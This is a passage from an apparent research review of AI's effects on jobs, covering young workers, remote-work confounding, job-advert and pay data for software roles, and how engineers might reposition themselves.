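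The effects of AI are hard to separate from those of remote work because the occupations most exposed to AI are mostly ones that people can do from home. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between AI exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.77, where 1 means an identical order. If remote work lowered the junior share of hires by five points and AI had no effect, a comparison of occupations by AI exposure could still wrongly attribute the decline to AI.

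| Kind of occupation | Number of occupations | Change in junior share of hires |
|---|---|---|
| High AI exposure, remote | 40 | −5 points |
| High AI exposure, on site | 10 | 0 |
| Low AI exposure, remote | 10 | −5 points |
| Low AI exposure, on site | 40 | 0 |

The junior share fell by an average of 4 points in the exposed occupations and 1 point in the others, which wrongly makes AI seem to have lowered it by three points. The researcher can see the mistake only by comparing remote occupations with remote ones and on-site with on-site. The result then depends on the 20 occupations that are either exposed or remote, but not both.

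Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure and remote work each predicted a large fall in the junior share of hires by 2025 when examined alone. When they included both, the effect of remote work held steady and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level indistinguishable from zero. In their example, financial analysts can work from home far more than carpenters can, and by 2025 about one in 20 new analyst hires had shifted from junior to senior, relative to carpenters.

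They then looked at whether firms had advertised remote jobs, rather than whether an occupation allows remote work. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire a smaller share of juniors than firms that had not but had similar exposure to AI and remote work. They had no equally broad record of which firms had adopted AI, so their test of remote work was more direct than their test of AI. Simulations suggested that errors in the AI scores would have to be implausibly large to produce their result.

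Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different answer from payroll data. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduced the gap between the most and least exposed young workers only from about 18 points to 15. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, they still found that exposure to AI predicted a smaller junior share of hires. The results may differ because the payroll study defines "junior" by age, while the résumé study uses a score based on job titles and work history. Payrolls are a more reliable record of who has a job, but these come from ADP, whose customers are not typical firms.

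The jobs that help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work are mostly non-technical. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists have high exposure to AI but work on site, while family therapists, lawyers and sales managers can often work remotely and have relatively low exposure to AI. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, so comparisons between occupations can't show whether a young programmer's difficulties come from AI or from remote work.

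Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic separated routine junior tasks from the rest of office work and put them in a form that machines can read. A manager who used to explain a task in person now writes it in a ticket, and an AI system can work from a ticket. If he is right, part of AI's effect on young workers came through remote work, and an estimate that holds remote work constant leaves that part out.

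What firms and young people can do about the problem depends on its cause. If remote work is to blame, firms can fix much of it with better training and more time in the office. Lambert and Schindler call this a reason for optimism and stress that their results concern only the relative hiring of juniors and seniors up to 2025.

### Unemployment by exposure

If AI were displacing many people, unemployment should have risen most among the workers most exposed to it. SIEPR reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of American workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth.

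Frank and colleagues, by contrast, found that exposed workers had lost their advantage. The difference is partly arithmetic. Exposed workers normally have much lower unemployment, so a similar rise in percentage points is a larger proportional increase for them. If unemployment had started at 2% for the most exposed group and 6% for the least exposed, the rates would have grown by 39% and 14% respectively.

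Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic identified exposed workers from records of what people do with AI, instead of from predictions. According to the newsletter Ready Salted Code, they found no statistically significant rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the most exposed quarter of workers. They estimate that their data would reveal a doubling of unemployment in that group, as in the Great Recession, so the result rules out a rise that large but not a smaller one.

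The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compares young graduates with other young workers. Graduates are much more likely to be in occupations exposed to AI, yet unemployment has risen for both groups over the past three years. The institute concludes that AI is probably not what is weakening the labour market. Its evidence shows that something other than AI is contributing, but doesn't rule out that AI adds to the problem for graduates in a few occupations.

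### How a small group disappears in an average

ADP's payrolls show how an overall figure can hide a larger fall within a group. In November 2022, about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Employment in those occupations then fell by 11% for this age group, enough on its own to shrink the whole group by about 6%. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of this, so the group shrank by only about 2%.

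Workers aged 22 to 25 are also less than a tenth of the workforce in these records, so those in exposed jobs were at most about 6% of it. An 11% fall in their employment removes roughly 0.6% of all jobs, while total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Total employment can therefore look healthy even though the market has shrunk considerably for graduates seeking a first job in these occupations.

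Unemployment figures can also miss this group because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A computer-science graduate who never finds work as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer, and if she takes a job in a café she counts as employed. Frank and colleagues point out a similar gap in benefit claims, because recent graduates often don't qualify and may have no previous occupation to record.

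Some evidence from abroad does concern entry to jobs. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in Canada the gap in people's chances of finding a job between highly exposed and unexposed occupations is much wider than it used to be, although workers leave both kinds of job at similar rates. In South Korea, most of the fall in youth employment since 2022 has been in highly exposed industries, many of which now employ more people in their fifties. South Korea's population is ageing fast, which would produce some of that shift even without AI.

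### The graduates of 2026

The most recent test covers the summer of 2026, when AI agents were already in wide use. Fairlie and Wu used the US government's monthly household survey, up to August 2026, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates are looking for work. So they compared that summer with earlier summers rather than the preceding spring.

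The graduates' unemployment rate rose in June 2026 and then began to fall, as in other years. It did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted the "sidelined unemployed", their term for people who said they wanted a job but had not looked for one in the past four weeks. Including them adds nearly two points to the graduates' rate, but the group had not grown significantly either. Unemployment in 2026 showed some link with how easily people can do an occupation remotely, which modestly supports Lambert and Schindler.

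This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026. It is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect, because the comparison is with the previous four years. If AI had already begun to hurt graduates in 2024, those years would include some of the damage. The monthly survey also samples few new graduates, so a moderate rise might not be statistically significant. The New York Fed figure that SIEPR cites, which covers a slightly different group, was already high before the summer. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier.

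### Workers and firms that use AI

Some studies follow people and firms that use AI, rather than comparing occupations by their exposure to it. In Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's Danish study, workers had changed how they divided their time and which tasks they did. Two years after ChatGPT's release, these changes had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. Workplaces that adopted AI neither created nor eliminated more jobs than others.

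Iscenko and Curto Millet add that employment among young workers fell in Denmark, as in America, but that comparing adopters with others does not link the fall to AI. This is relevant to the timing dispute as an example of young workers losing ground in the AI years for some other reason. The Danish findings may not apply to America, however, and two years is a short time for changes in tasks to alter pay, especially if employers are slow to rewrite job descriptions and salary scales.

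In America, firms that pay for AI have been growing. Ramp and Revelio Labs studied more than 21,000 firms from early 2021 to early 2026. Ramp manages business spending and can see what its customers pay AI suppliers. SIEPR reports that employment rose by 10% in the two years after a firm adopted AI, mainly because of growth at the firms that spent most per employee. Entry-level employment at the heaviest spenders grew by 12%, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). Humlum told NPR that firms paying a lot for AI "are hiring more than anyone else".

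Hosseini and Lichtinger found the opposite for juniors at firms that advertised for someone to install AI. The two studies identify adopters in different ways, and Ramp acknowledges that its customers lean towards technology firms. A company with booming sales can afford both AI subscriptions and new graduates, so growth may explain the AI spending rather than result from it. Firms that use AI may also win customers from those that don't. If an adopter hires 12 more juniors and its rival hires 15 fewer, the country has three fewer junior jobs even though the adopter's hiring has grown.

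Still, Ramp's result is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that a firm buys AI and no longer needs beginners. SIEPR cites Census Bureau data in which only 5% of firms say AI has changed their employment, and as many of these report gains as losses.

### Where the data end

Much of the evidence on both sides predates the AI agents that now do whole pieces of work. Frank and colleagues cover the years up to 2024, and Humlum and Vestergaard cover about the same period. The Swedish employment records and Hosseini and Lichtinger's résumé data stop in early 2025, and Iscenko and Curto Millet's job adverts stop in August 2025. OpenAI's records of Codex use show that people have since begun to hand much larger tasks to agents.

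A study that finds no effect from chat assistants in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of agents in 2026, and a study that attributes job losses to chat assistants may have found the effect of something else. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. If he is right, the early fall in hiring is a poor guide to AI's effect, whichever explanation for the fall is correct.

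Of these sources, only the ADP payrolls and Fairlie and Wu's survey extend beyond early 2026. In the payrolls, the gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs was still widening in June, but the survey found no significant change among graduates over the summer. The payroll data end before many of that year's graduates would have started work, so they cannot yet show how many of those graduates were hired.

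## Job advertisements and pay: which technical roles gain and which lose

Job adverts give the most detailed picture of which technical roles employers want. Unlike a payroll record, an advert often lists a job's tasks and skills as well as its pay. But many of the best-known analyses come from companies that sell consultancy, recruitment services or pay software.

### Professionalised and democratised jobs

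PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) covers more than a billion job adverts from six continents. Following Autor and Thompson, PwC sorts jobs by which of their tasks AI takes over. In a "professionalised" job, AI does the easier tasks and leaves people the harder ones. A recruiter, for example, can let software screen CVs and spend her time negotiating contracts. In a "democratised" job, AI does the expert tasks, as computers did in inventory clerks' jobs.

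| | Professionalised jobs | Democratised jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adverts | 22% | 52% |
| Growth in adverts, 2018–2025 | 39% | 17% |
| Growth in average advertised pay, 2021–2025 | 37% | 26% |
| Growth in number of skills requested, 2018–2025 | 68% | 33% |

The other 26% of adverts are for jobs that AI barely affects, such as chef and mechanic. PwC calculated the growth rates from only six countries, because data for the others didn't go back far enough.

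PwC found that advertised pay grew 37% in professionalised jobs and 26% in the other kind between 2021 and 2025, which it reports as 42% faster growth. A job advertised at $100,000 in 2021 would have been advertised four years later at $137,000 if it was professionalised and $126,000 if it wasn't. The number of adverts grew for both kinds of job, so they don't form a K by the strict definition. The advert counts also start four years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't explain all of the gap in advert growth.

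PwC's results only partly fit Autor and Thompson's theory, which predicts that professionalised jobs will gain in pay but shrink in number. PwC found faster growth in both their pay and their adverts. Demand for some professionalised work may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI, which would hide the predicted fall in employment. PwC does give one example that matches the theory. Adverts for managers of childcare services, a democratised job, have risen by 111% since 2019, while their pay has risen by only 8%.

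PwC classes software developers as "democratised" and lists IT systems administrators among the jobs in which AI most lowers the expertise required. Using one label for all developers hides the difference that Autor and Thompson noted between senior and junior engineers.

PwC also analysed entry-level jobs separately. In the quarter of American occupations most exposed to AI, entry-level adverts grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025 in roles that had taken on many skills formerly asked of experienced staff, such as managing people, and fell by 10% in other roles. This split is K-shaped, but PwC's method of sorting roles may have helped to produce it. PwC counts a skill as new if it had at most five mentions in an occupation's entry-level adverts in 2019 and more than ten in 2025. If an occupation's adverts triple from 200 to 600, a skill that appears in 2% of them goes from 4 mentions to 12 and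 counts as new, even though the typical advert has not changed. Occupations whose adverts grew quickly were therefore more likely to be classed as having taken on many new skills.

### What the 62% premium measures

The AI-skill premium is the extra pay for jobs or workers with AI skills, compared with similar ones without. PwC puts it at 62%, up from 57% a year earlier. Within each sector, PwC compares average advertised pay for jobs that ask for at least one AI skill with the average for all other jobs. It does not adjust for education, experience or location, so the comparison is cruder than PwC's illustration of two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills.

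Suppose a sector pays engineers $150,000 and office staff $60,000, and an AI skill adds 5% to either salary. If 70% of the adverts that ask for AI skills are for engineers and 30% for office staff, the average salary in those adverts is $129,150. If 20% of the other adverts are for engineers and 80% for office staff, their average is $78,000. PwC's method would give a premium of 66%, although an engineer who learned the skill would gain 5%.

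The sector figures suggest something like this happens. The premium is 118% in consumer markets, where AI adverts are probably for data scientists and many of the others for shop staff. It is 84% in technology, media and telecoms, 53% in financial services and 16% in government.

A large technology company may also pay all its engineers more than a regional insurer and be more likely to ask for AI skills, so an engineer who learned AI and stayed at the insurer would get little of that extra pay. Ability is harder to adjust for. People who learned to build AI systems early may have been unusually good engineers who would have earned more anyway. To measure the gain from learning AI, a researcher would need to follow the same people before and after they learned it and compare them with similar people who didn't.

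Job adverts also often contain poor information about pay, which is why Liu and Webber (2026) left it out of their study, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*. Their data came from Lightcast, the job-data company that PwC also used.

Pave sells software for setting pay and can see what its customers' staff earn. Its *2026 Merit Cycle Report* (2026) found that engineers who work on AI and machine learning earn 19% more than their peers in research and development. This is a better guide than the 62% figure because it compares technical staff with each other. However, an engineer would have to get a different job to earn the premium, and ability may still explain part of it.

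Even if the whole 62% premium were due to the skill itself, it might not last. Suppose firms could replace AI-skilled workers with others as easily as Katz and Murphy found they could replace graduates with non-graduates. Doubling the relative supply of AI-skilled workers would then lower the log pay gap by 0.69 × 0.71 = 0.49. A 62% premium is a log gap of 0.48, so one doubling would remove it unless demand grew too. So far demand has grown quickly. According to PwC, adverts asking for at least one AI skill rose by 69% in 2025, while all adverts rose by 9%.

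### Developer adverts recover from a low base

American job adverts for software developers rose by almost 15% from late February 2025 to June 2026, while adverts for all jobs fell by 7%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Developer adverts had fallen by more than half over 2022 and 2023, and were weak for several years, as we would expect if AI were making developers easier to replace. In June 2026 they were still 27.5% below their level of February 2020.

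Between May 2022 and May 2026, job adverts fell furthest in the occupations most exposed to AI, but in the final year they also recovered most in those occupations. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that the recovery began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Code, but accepts that the timing doesn't prove Claude Code caused it. Employers may also have cut hiring too far in 2023 and had to start again.

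Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in developer adverts between May 2025 and May 2026, and adverts with AI in the title made up 37%. The two overlap, since an advert for a senior AI engineer counts in both. Fortune (2026) reports that by April more than 47% of developer adverts mentioned AI. A mention can refer to anything from building AI systems to using a coding assistant, so this share is weaker evidence of demand for scarce skills than the share with AI in the title.

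Britain had a similar split in August 2026. Firms posted about 10% fewer vacancies than in January 2025, but adverts for software developers had risen by 14%, again largely for senior and AI roles, according to Fortune (2026). In Germany, however, developers' share of all adverts was still falling in June.

### Coder employment: slower growth, not a fall

In *AI and Coder Employment*, the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) counted people in work rather than job adverts, using the US government's monthly household survey up to the start of 2026. They defined coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 5.8 million jobs or 3.7% of employment. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1% a year afterwards. Growth stopped in the industries that employ the most coders.

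Some of this slowdown occurred because software companies' total employment grew more slowly. To separate out this effect, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders' share of each industry's workforce had stayed the same. For example, if an industry with 400 coders grows by 5%, it should have 420. If it has only 408, the shortfall of 12 is specific to coders. By this measure, growth in coder employment has been about 3 percentage points a year lower since ChatGPT's release, which amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer jobs over three years.

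Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the missing coders will have found other work, some of it in management jobs that now involve coding. The 2022 tax change may also have contributed, although the slowdown appears in industries with few coders too.

The timing is ambiguous. The gap widened most in mid-2024, which would fit a gradual response to improving AI, but a statistical test for sudden changes found one in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group a quarter larger or smaller, about half of their estimates lost statistical significance, though nearly all still pointed to slower growth. They found no break in coders' average pay in 2022, though a growing share of experienced coders could have hidden one.

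### Engineering teams become more senior

Pave's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)* (2026) covers more than 9,000 companies. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of software engineers at the two lowest levels fell from 22.9% to 16.7%, while the share at two senior levels rose from 9.1% to 11.6%. The share at all other levels, mostly mid-career engineers, rose from 68.0% to 71.7%, a larger gain in percentage points than at the senior levels.

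The number of entry-level engineers probably fell along with their share at the typical company, because holding it steady would have required the total to grow by 37% in under two years (22.9/16.7 = 1.37). Firms joining or leaving Pave's records could account for part of the drop in share. Promotion could too, because juniors hired in the boom of 2021 and 2022 moved up and firms didn't replace them all.

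Pave has published conflicting figures for the same period. *Are Software Engineers Being Replaced by AI?* (Neti, 2026) reports that the entry-level share fell from 19.2% to 13.9%. The shares differ between Pave's posts, perhaps because the posts cover different sets of companies, but the proportional falls are almost identical, at 27% and 28%, so the decline is more reliable than either starting share.

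### Why adverts rise while junior employment falls

Payroll records show fewer young people in AI-exposed occupations, yet adverts for developers, one of the most exposed occupations, are rising. Both can be true because payrolls cover everyone in work, not just new hires. Suppose employers post 100 developer adverts one year, half of them for juniors, and 115 the next. If 11 of the extra 15 are for senior staff, 54 are for juniors. If employers fill all 54 junior jobs but 64 juniors are promoted or leave that year, the number of juniors falls by 10, even though junior adverts have increased.

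A rise in adverts could overstate the rise in hiring, because employers don't hire someone new for every advert. They withdraw some when budgets change and give other jobs to people they already employ, and Jones complained that some employers advertise AI roles mainly to learn from applicants. Pave's records suggest that at least part of the recovery is real, as a fixed group of companies hired 9% more software engineers in 2025 than in 2024.

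### Different jobs and rewritten jobs

A count of developer adverts can also miss changes in the work. Wang and colleagues scored each advert separately and asked how much of the movement away from AI-exposed work came from firms advertising different jobs, and how much from firms rewriting the descriptions of the same jobs.

Suppose half of all adverts are for developers, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for technicians, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.50. Later, developers make up 40% of adverts, and employers have rewritten their tasks so that their exposure is 0.7. The average is now 0.40. The method divides the fall of 0.10 into parts:

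- Different jobs: (−0.1 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = −0.06
- Rewritten jobs: 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.05
- Both at once: −0.1 × −0.1 = +0.01

The researchers grouped the real adverts by occupation, industry and seniority. Changes in which jobs firms advertised accounted for 52% of the movement from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, rewritten jobs for 39.5%, and the overlap between the two for the rest. Studies that give each occupation a fixed exposure score can't detect the rewriting.

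Average exposure fell only about 4%, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. Some of the change may be in wording rather than in work, since employers can drop a task from an advert while staff still do it. Among senior adverts, the shift towards less exposed jobs began in the second quarter of 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. The comparison by seniority is also weak, because 87% of the adverts did not clearly state a level and were put in an intermediate group.

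Liu and Webber compared the total number of adverts with two measures of AI adoption: the share of firms in an industry that told the Census Bureau they used AI, and how often a firm's own earlier adverts had asked for AI experience. Neither measure predicted fewer adverts between September 2023 and November 2025. Taken at face value, their estimates for individual firms imply that AI raised the number of adverts in 2025 by about 0.1% or less, which they treat as no effect.

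This doesn't contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI. A firm that replaces ten junior adverts with ten senior ones posts as many as before. Liu and Webber did not look at individual occupations, and say that hiring elsewhere must have offset any large losses in some of them. Liu and Webber, Wang and colleagues, and PwC all use Lightcast's adverts, so an error in how Lightcast collects them could affect all three sets of results.

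### The figure of 3.2 jobs per candidate

As evidence of a severe shortage on the upper arm, Jones cited 3.2 AI jobs for every qualified candidate, a figure he credited to ManpowerGroup. The counts behind the ratio are about 1.6 million open AI positions worldwide and 518,000 qualified candidates, which gives 3.1. AI Tech Connect, in *The AI Talent Gap*, and AlgeriaTech both attribute these counts to Second Talent, not ManpowerGroup. Second Talent's research was issued through a press-release service.

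The counts of AI vacancies and qualified candidates both depend heavily on definitions. As interface's *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* explains, researchers often count a vacancy as an AI vacancy if it mentions one AI skill, while others require two. If a stricter rule removed 40% of the positions and a looser definition of "qualified" doubled the number of candidates, there would be 0.93 jobs per candidate and no shortage.

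The balance between jobs and candidates also varies by skill level. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, compared job adverts with workers' profiles in 31 countries and found surpluses as well as shortages. Shortages were most visible at the foundational and most advanced levels, while the middle level made up most of both demand and supply. The consultancy Bain forecast a smaller gap than Jones did, of about two jobs per candidate, which could leave half of American AI jobs unfilled by 2027.

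The pay premium and the growth in adverts make some shortage of AI engineers plausible. The 3.2 figure adds little to that evidence, and it doesn't show how likely any one person is to get a job. A firm can be short of people who have run AI systems for years and still reject hundreds of applicants who have only taken a course.

### Which specialities gain

SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people, gives the most detailed breakdown of engineering roles in its *State of Talent Report* (2026). Since ChatGPT's release, the share of engineering jobs has grown by 39% for AI and machine-learning engineers, by 30% for forward-deployed engineers, who help customers install and use AI, and by 28% for research engineers. Front-end engineers, who build the parts of a website or app that users see, have lost about 25% of their share. A company where they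 made up 12% of engineers would now have 9%.

Pave ranks jobs by how quickly their shares of new hires and existing staff are changing. In the first quarter of 2026, AI engineers ranked first and web development was among the ten "coldest" jobs. The two sources agree on web work, but both measure shares, so the number of web developers could still have grown at companies that expanded.

Not all specialists are on the upper arm of the K. Front-end engineering is a speciality, but it is losing ground because, according to SignalFire, "backend generalists" can now build interfaces with AI. These engineers have deep skill in server software and take on neighbouring work, so they are closer to hybrid builders than to generalists. Machine-learning engineering, also a speciality, is growing. As in Freund and Mann's model, a specialist's prospects depend on whether AI takes over the task they are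 best at.

In the table, evidence is strong if different kinds of data agree, moderate if two similar sources agree, and weak if it rests on one company's figures or on sources that conflict. The ratings apply to the direction of change, not to AI's part in it.

| Role | Direction | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine-learning engineers | Up | PwC: adverts asking for AI skills up 69% in 2025. SignalFire: share of engineers up 39% since ChatGPT. Pave: pay 19% above peers | Strong |
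| Senior software engineers | Up | Pave: from 9.1% to 11.6% of software engineers. Indeed Hiring Lab: 71% of the rise in developer adverts | Strong |
| Coders as a whole | Still growing, but more slowly | Crane and Soto: growth about 3 points a year lower. Indeed Hiring Lab: developer adverts recovering, but 27.5% below 2020 | Strong |
| Entry-level software engineers | Down | Pave: from 22.9% to 16.7% of software engineers. Payroll records: fewer young developers | Strong |
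| Front-end and web developers | Down relative to other engineers | SignalFire: share down about 25%. Pave: among the ten coldest jobs | Moderate |
| Security staff | Up slightly | SignalFire: share up 3%. Pave: security operations among the ten hottest jobs | Moderate |
| Forward-deployed engineers | Up relative to other engineers | SignalFire: share up 30% | Weak |
| Firmware engineers | Up | Pave: among the ten hottest jobs | Weak |
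| Network and systems administrators | Down | Pave: among the ten coldest jobs | Weak |
| Product managers | Mixed | SignalFire: hiring down 39% since 2019 at 12 large technology firms, up 2% at start-ups. Lenny's Newsletter: openings at a three-year high | Weak |
| Designers | Down | SignalFire: hiring down 48% since 2019 at the large firms and 22% at start-ups | Weak |

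## How people in technical fields can reposition themselves

AI engineers make up a growing share of engineering teams and front-end engineers a shrinking one. A front-end engineer benefits from this shift only if she can become an AI engineer. Researchers have to follow engineers' careers to find out who makes that move and what they learned that made it possible.

### How one job prepares people for the next

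Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, used LinkedIn profiles collected by Revelio Labs to trace young people's moves between occupations. In their first ten years of work, they quickly move to better-paid, less routine jobs. For example, programming may teach someone the skills she later needs to manage a software team. AI can do more of the programmer's work than of the manager's, so her current exposure to AI is a poor predictor of her later exposure.

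Gaur then built a model in which young people choose between first jobs that offer different chances to learn. In this model, automating one occupation can lead firms to automate more of the jobs above it, probably because fewer people learn to do them. Suppose 1,000 people a year start as programmers and 200 eventually become software managers. If firms hire only 500 programmers, about 100 will be ready to manage. Managers' pay will rise, and firms will have more reason to buy software that does part of the managers' work.

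Young people can also start in a different occupation. In Gaur's model, this softens the long-run effect of automation on relative wages and spreads the gains more evenly. If product analysts also learn much of what a software manager needs, some would-be programmers can start as analysts instead. This result is more encouraging for students than for a 35-year-old programmer, who has already chosen where to start.

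Some of the histories in such data are wrong because people edit them. According to *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, 19.7% of established American LinkedIn users changed the title or description of a job after leaving it. In technology and information the figure was 31.6%, according to The Next Web's *Workers are rewriting their LinkedIn histories*. A snapshot taken in 2026 would overstate how common AI skills were in 2022 by about 30%. Gaur studies occupations, not AI skills, so the error is probably smaller there. But if a web developer renames an old job "software engineer", Gaur would still see a different career path.

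### Who learns from whom

In the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026), it matters whom a beginner works for because novices become as skilled as the expert who hires them. Each expert hires several novices, who have no savings and can't borrow to pay for a place with the best experts, so they offer their labour in exchange. When machines take over part of that labour, the best experts need fewer novices, and the remaining novices have to learn from weaker experts. Output rises immediately, but later generations of experts may know less than they would have without the automation.

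The table gives an invented example with eight novices, all of whom have jobs in every row.

| | Novices with an expert of skill 10 | With experts of skill 5 | With experts of skill 2 | Average skill of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Each project needs half as many novices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.75 |
| The same, but the best expert runs three projects | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8.75 |

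A count of junior jobs would not show the damage in the second row. The third row shows the opposite possibility, where AI saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects and more novices. Ide thinks the evidence so far looks more like the second row because employment has been weaker among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. He concedes that there is little direct evidence on where those workers went instead.

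In a trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, David Autor and six Google employees tested whether beginners learn while they use AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). They gave a randomly chosen two thirds of the lawyers an AI drafting assistant. After 90 days, lawyers at an independent firm, who didn't know which drafts involved AI, rated the AI-assisted ones 0.38 standard deviations higher. The researchers then took the tool away and tested the lawyers' own judgement. Lawyers with at least seven years in practice had improved on average, but the juniors had not.

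Google made the tool and paid for the study, but the result for juniors hardly helps to sell it. That result also conflicts with the call-centre study, in which support agents seemed to have learned from AI's suggestions. A support agent can learn a good reply by reading it, but drafting a patent requires judging what to claim, and the finished text doesn't explain that judgement. Much of software design also depends on judgements that the finished work doesn't explain. Three months is short, though, and nobody has run the same test with programmers.

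For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed software people in South Korea about the same problem in March 2026. Through their own contacts, they found six engineers with at least six years' experience and eight students or recent graduates. The senior engineers now use AI for much of the work they used to give to juniors. One, who runs a start-up, had let many juniors go and saw no effect on productivity. Another, at a large company, said juniors there still did much the same work, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training at large firms protects junior work, though they base this mainly on the contrast between these two people.

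Both groups said the missing skill is knowing how work should not be done. One student got the same grade in two similar courses, but in the one where AI could do the assignments, he felt he had mostly become better at using ChatGPT. He had tried to work without it but gave up because his classmates were getting nearly perfect marks.

The groups disagreed about how serious the problem is. The seniors mostly thought it manageable. One said a junior could easily fill gaps in knowledge with AI, but he also said he would give a lot of credit to applicants who had worked directly with real data. The students said they were losing the chance to get that experience. Another senior put his hopes in children who grow up building things with AI, which doesn't help people graduating now. None of the eight students had started a career as an engineer, so the study includes the seniors' view of what juniors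 lose at work but not the view of working juniors.

### Where people go when their occupation shrinks

*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), projects that about 11 million Americans may need to change occupation over the next decade, with a range from 6 million to 16 million. It rates each possible move from a declining occupation to a growing one by demand for the new job, the overlap in skills, the change in pay and the time needed to get any legally required credential.

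Only about one in seven of these workers has a "direct" path, with little or no retraining and no loss of income. Almost half have only an "unpaved" path, with a large skills gap, lower pay or extra credentials. The rest could move by learning more or accepting a pay cut. Credentials are a common obstacle, since roughly 85% of growing jobs require them.

These figures are modelled and mostly concern workers outside technical fields. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, mainly in offices, shops and transport. McKinsey's measure of skill overlap can also make a move between technical jobs look easier than it is. If a server-engineering job requires 20 skills and a front-end developer has 14 of them, the overlap is 70%, but the missing six may include those needed to prevent a data breach.

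The moves people actually make look worse than the ones they could make. According to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Americans in declining occupations with high AI exposure change occupation more often than others, but are 5.2 times as likely to enter another declining occupation as a growing one. Nearly 70% move down or sideways. This fits Freund and Mann's account of "trapped" workers. These figures cover all such occupations together, so engineers may do better than the average.

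### A specialist whose main task AI now does

The evidence favours specialists staying in the field they know and shifting towards checking agents' work and taking responsibility for the result. A database specialist, for example, would spend less time writing queries and more time checking the ones agents write. In an experiment at IG Group, people who knew what a good article looked like could turn an AI draft into one, but technologists couldn't. Sumner and Toub, who directed agents through the two Rust rewrites, also knew the original programs or languages well. This evidence is moderate at best, because the experiment was small and the rewrites are success stories.

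There may also be too few of these jobs. If a firm has ten such specialists who each spent a fifth of their time checking, and checking now takes twice as long, there is only enough checking for four full-time jobs (10 × 0.2 × 2). The other six specialists need new work, and they will have more choice if they look for it before the firm realises this.

Technical specialists can move to a neighbouring field, but the closest one may also be exposed to AI. A query specialist could easily move into writing routine reports, which AI also does. She would probably be safer helping customers decide what data a new product should keep, because that work uses her knowledge of bad data but depends less on writing code. No study has compared engineers who made these two moves, so the case for the second rests on theory.

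### A specialist whose task remains

Specialists whose main task AI can't yet do have the least reason to reposition themselves. They can give their side tasks to agents and spend the time saved on the work they are known for. The patent trial suggests that experienced people can keep improving while they use AI.

Employers also seem to want experienced specialists. Orosz (2026) interviewed more than 50 hiring managers, engineers and engineering leaders for *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, published in his newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer. A recruiter at a large cloud company had 20 openings and couldn't find enough engineers for distributed systems, in which many computers work as one. A British engineer with 13 years' experience said that jobs like his current one, building data pipelines, were fairly easy to find, but that breaking into anything else was not. These are individual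 accounts, but they are consistent with Indeed's and Pave's figures, which show demand for senior engineers.

The British engineer's experience also shows the risk. If AI learns to build data pipelines, he will need other work, but employers want to hire him only for pipelines. In Ide and Talamàs's model, an expert gains from agents only while she can solve problems that they can't. She could check this by recording how often she corrects them. If she corrected one answer in five last year and one in fifty this year on equally hard problems, her advantage is shrinking, and she should start learning a neighbouring skill. This warning sign is inferred from the model, and nobody has tested it.

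### A generalist

One London engineer told Orosz that he had six years' experience, first in front-end work, then on servers and most recently on tools for other developers. He was getting no interviews, and blamed his lack of a speciality. A technical lead at a Los Angeles start-up, however, had trouble finding a "product engineer" with a good eye for design who could build both the front end and the server side of a product. Both descriptions are of people with broad skills, but the start-up also wanted judgement about design, whereas the engineer listed only the areas he had worked in.

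The evidence leans towards becoming solid in one skill and using the others around it, as a hybrid builder does, but it is weak because no study follows generalists who did this and compares them with those who didn't. Several specialists told Orosz that they couldn't get interviews either, and Noah Smith expects companies to want generalists who can fill whatever gaps AI leaves. A generalist who is valued at her current company has good reason to deepen a skill there, where colleagues know her work, before looking for another job.

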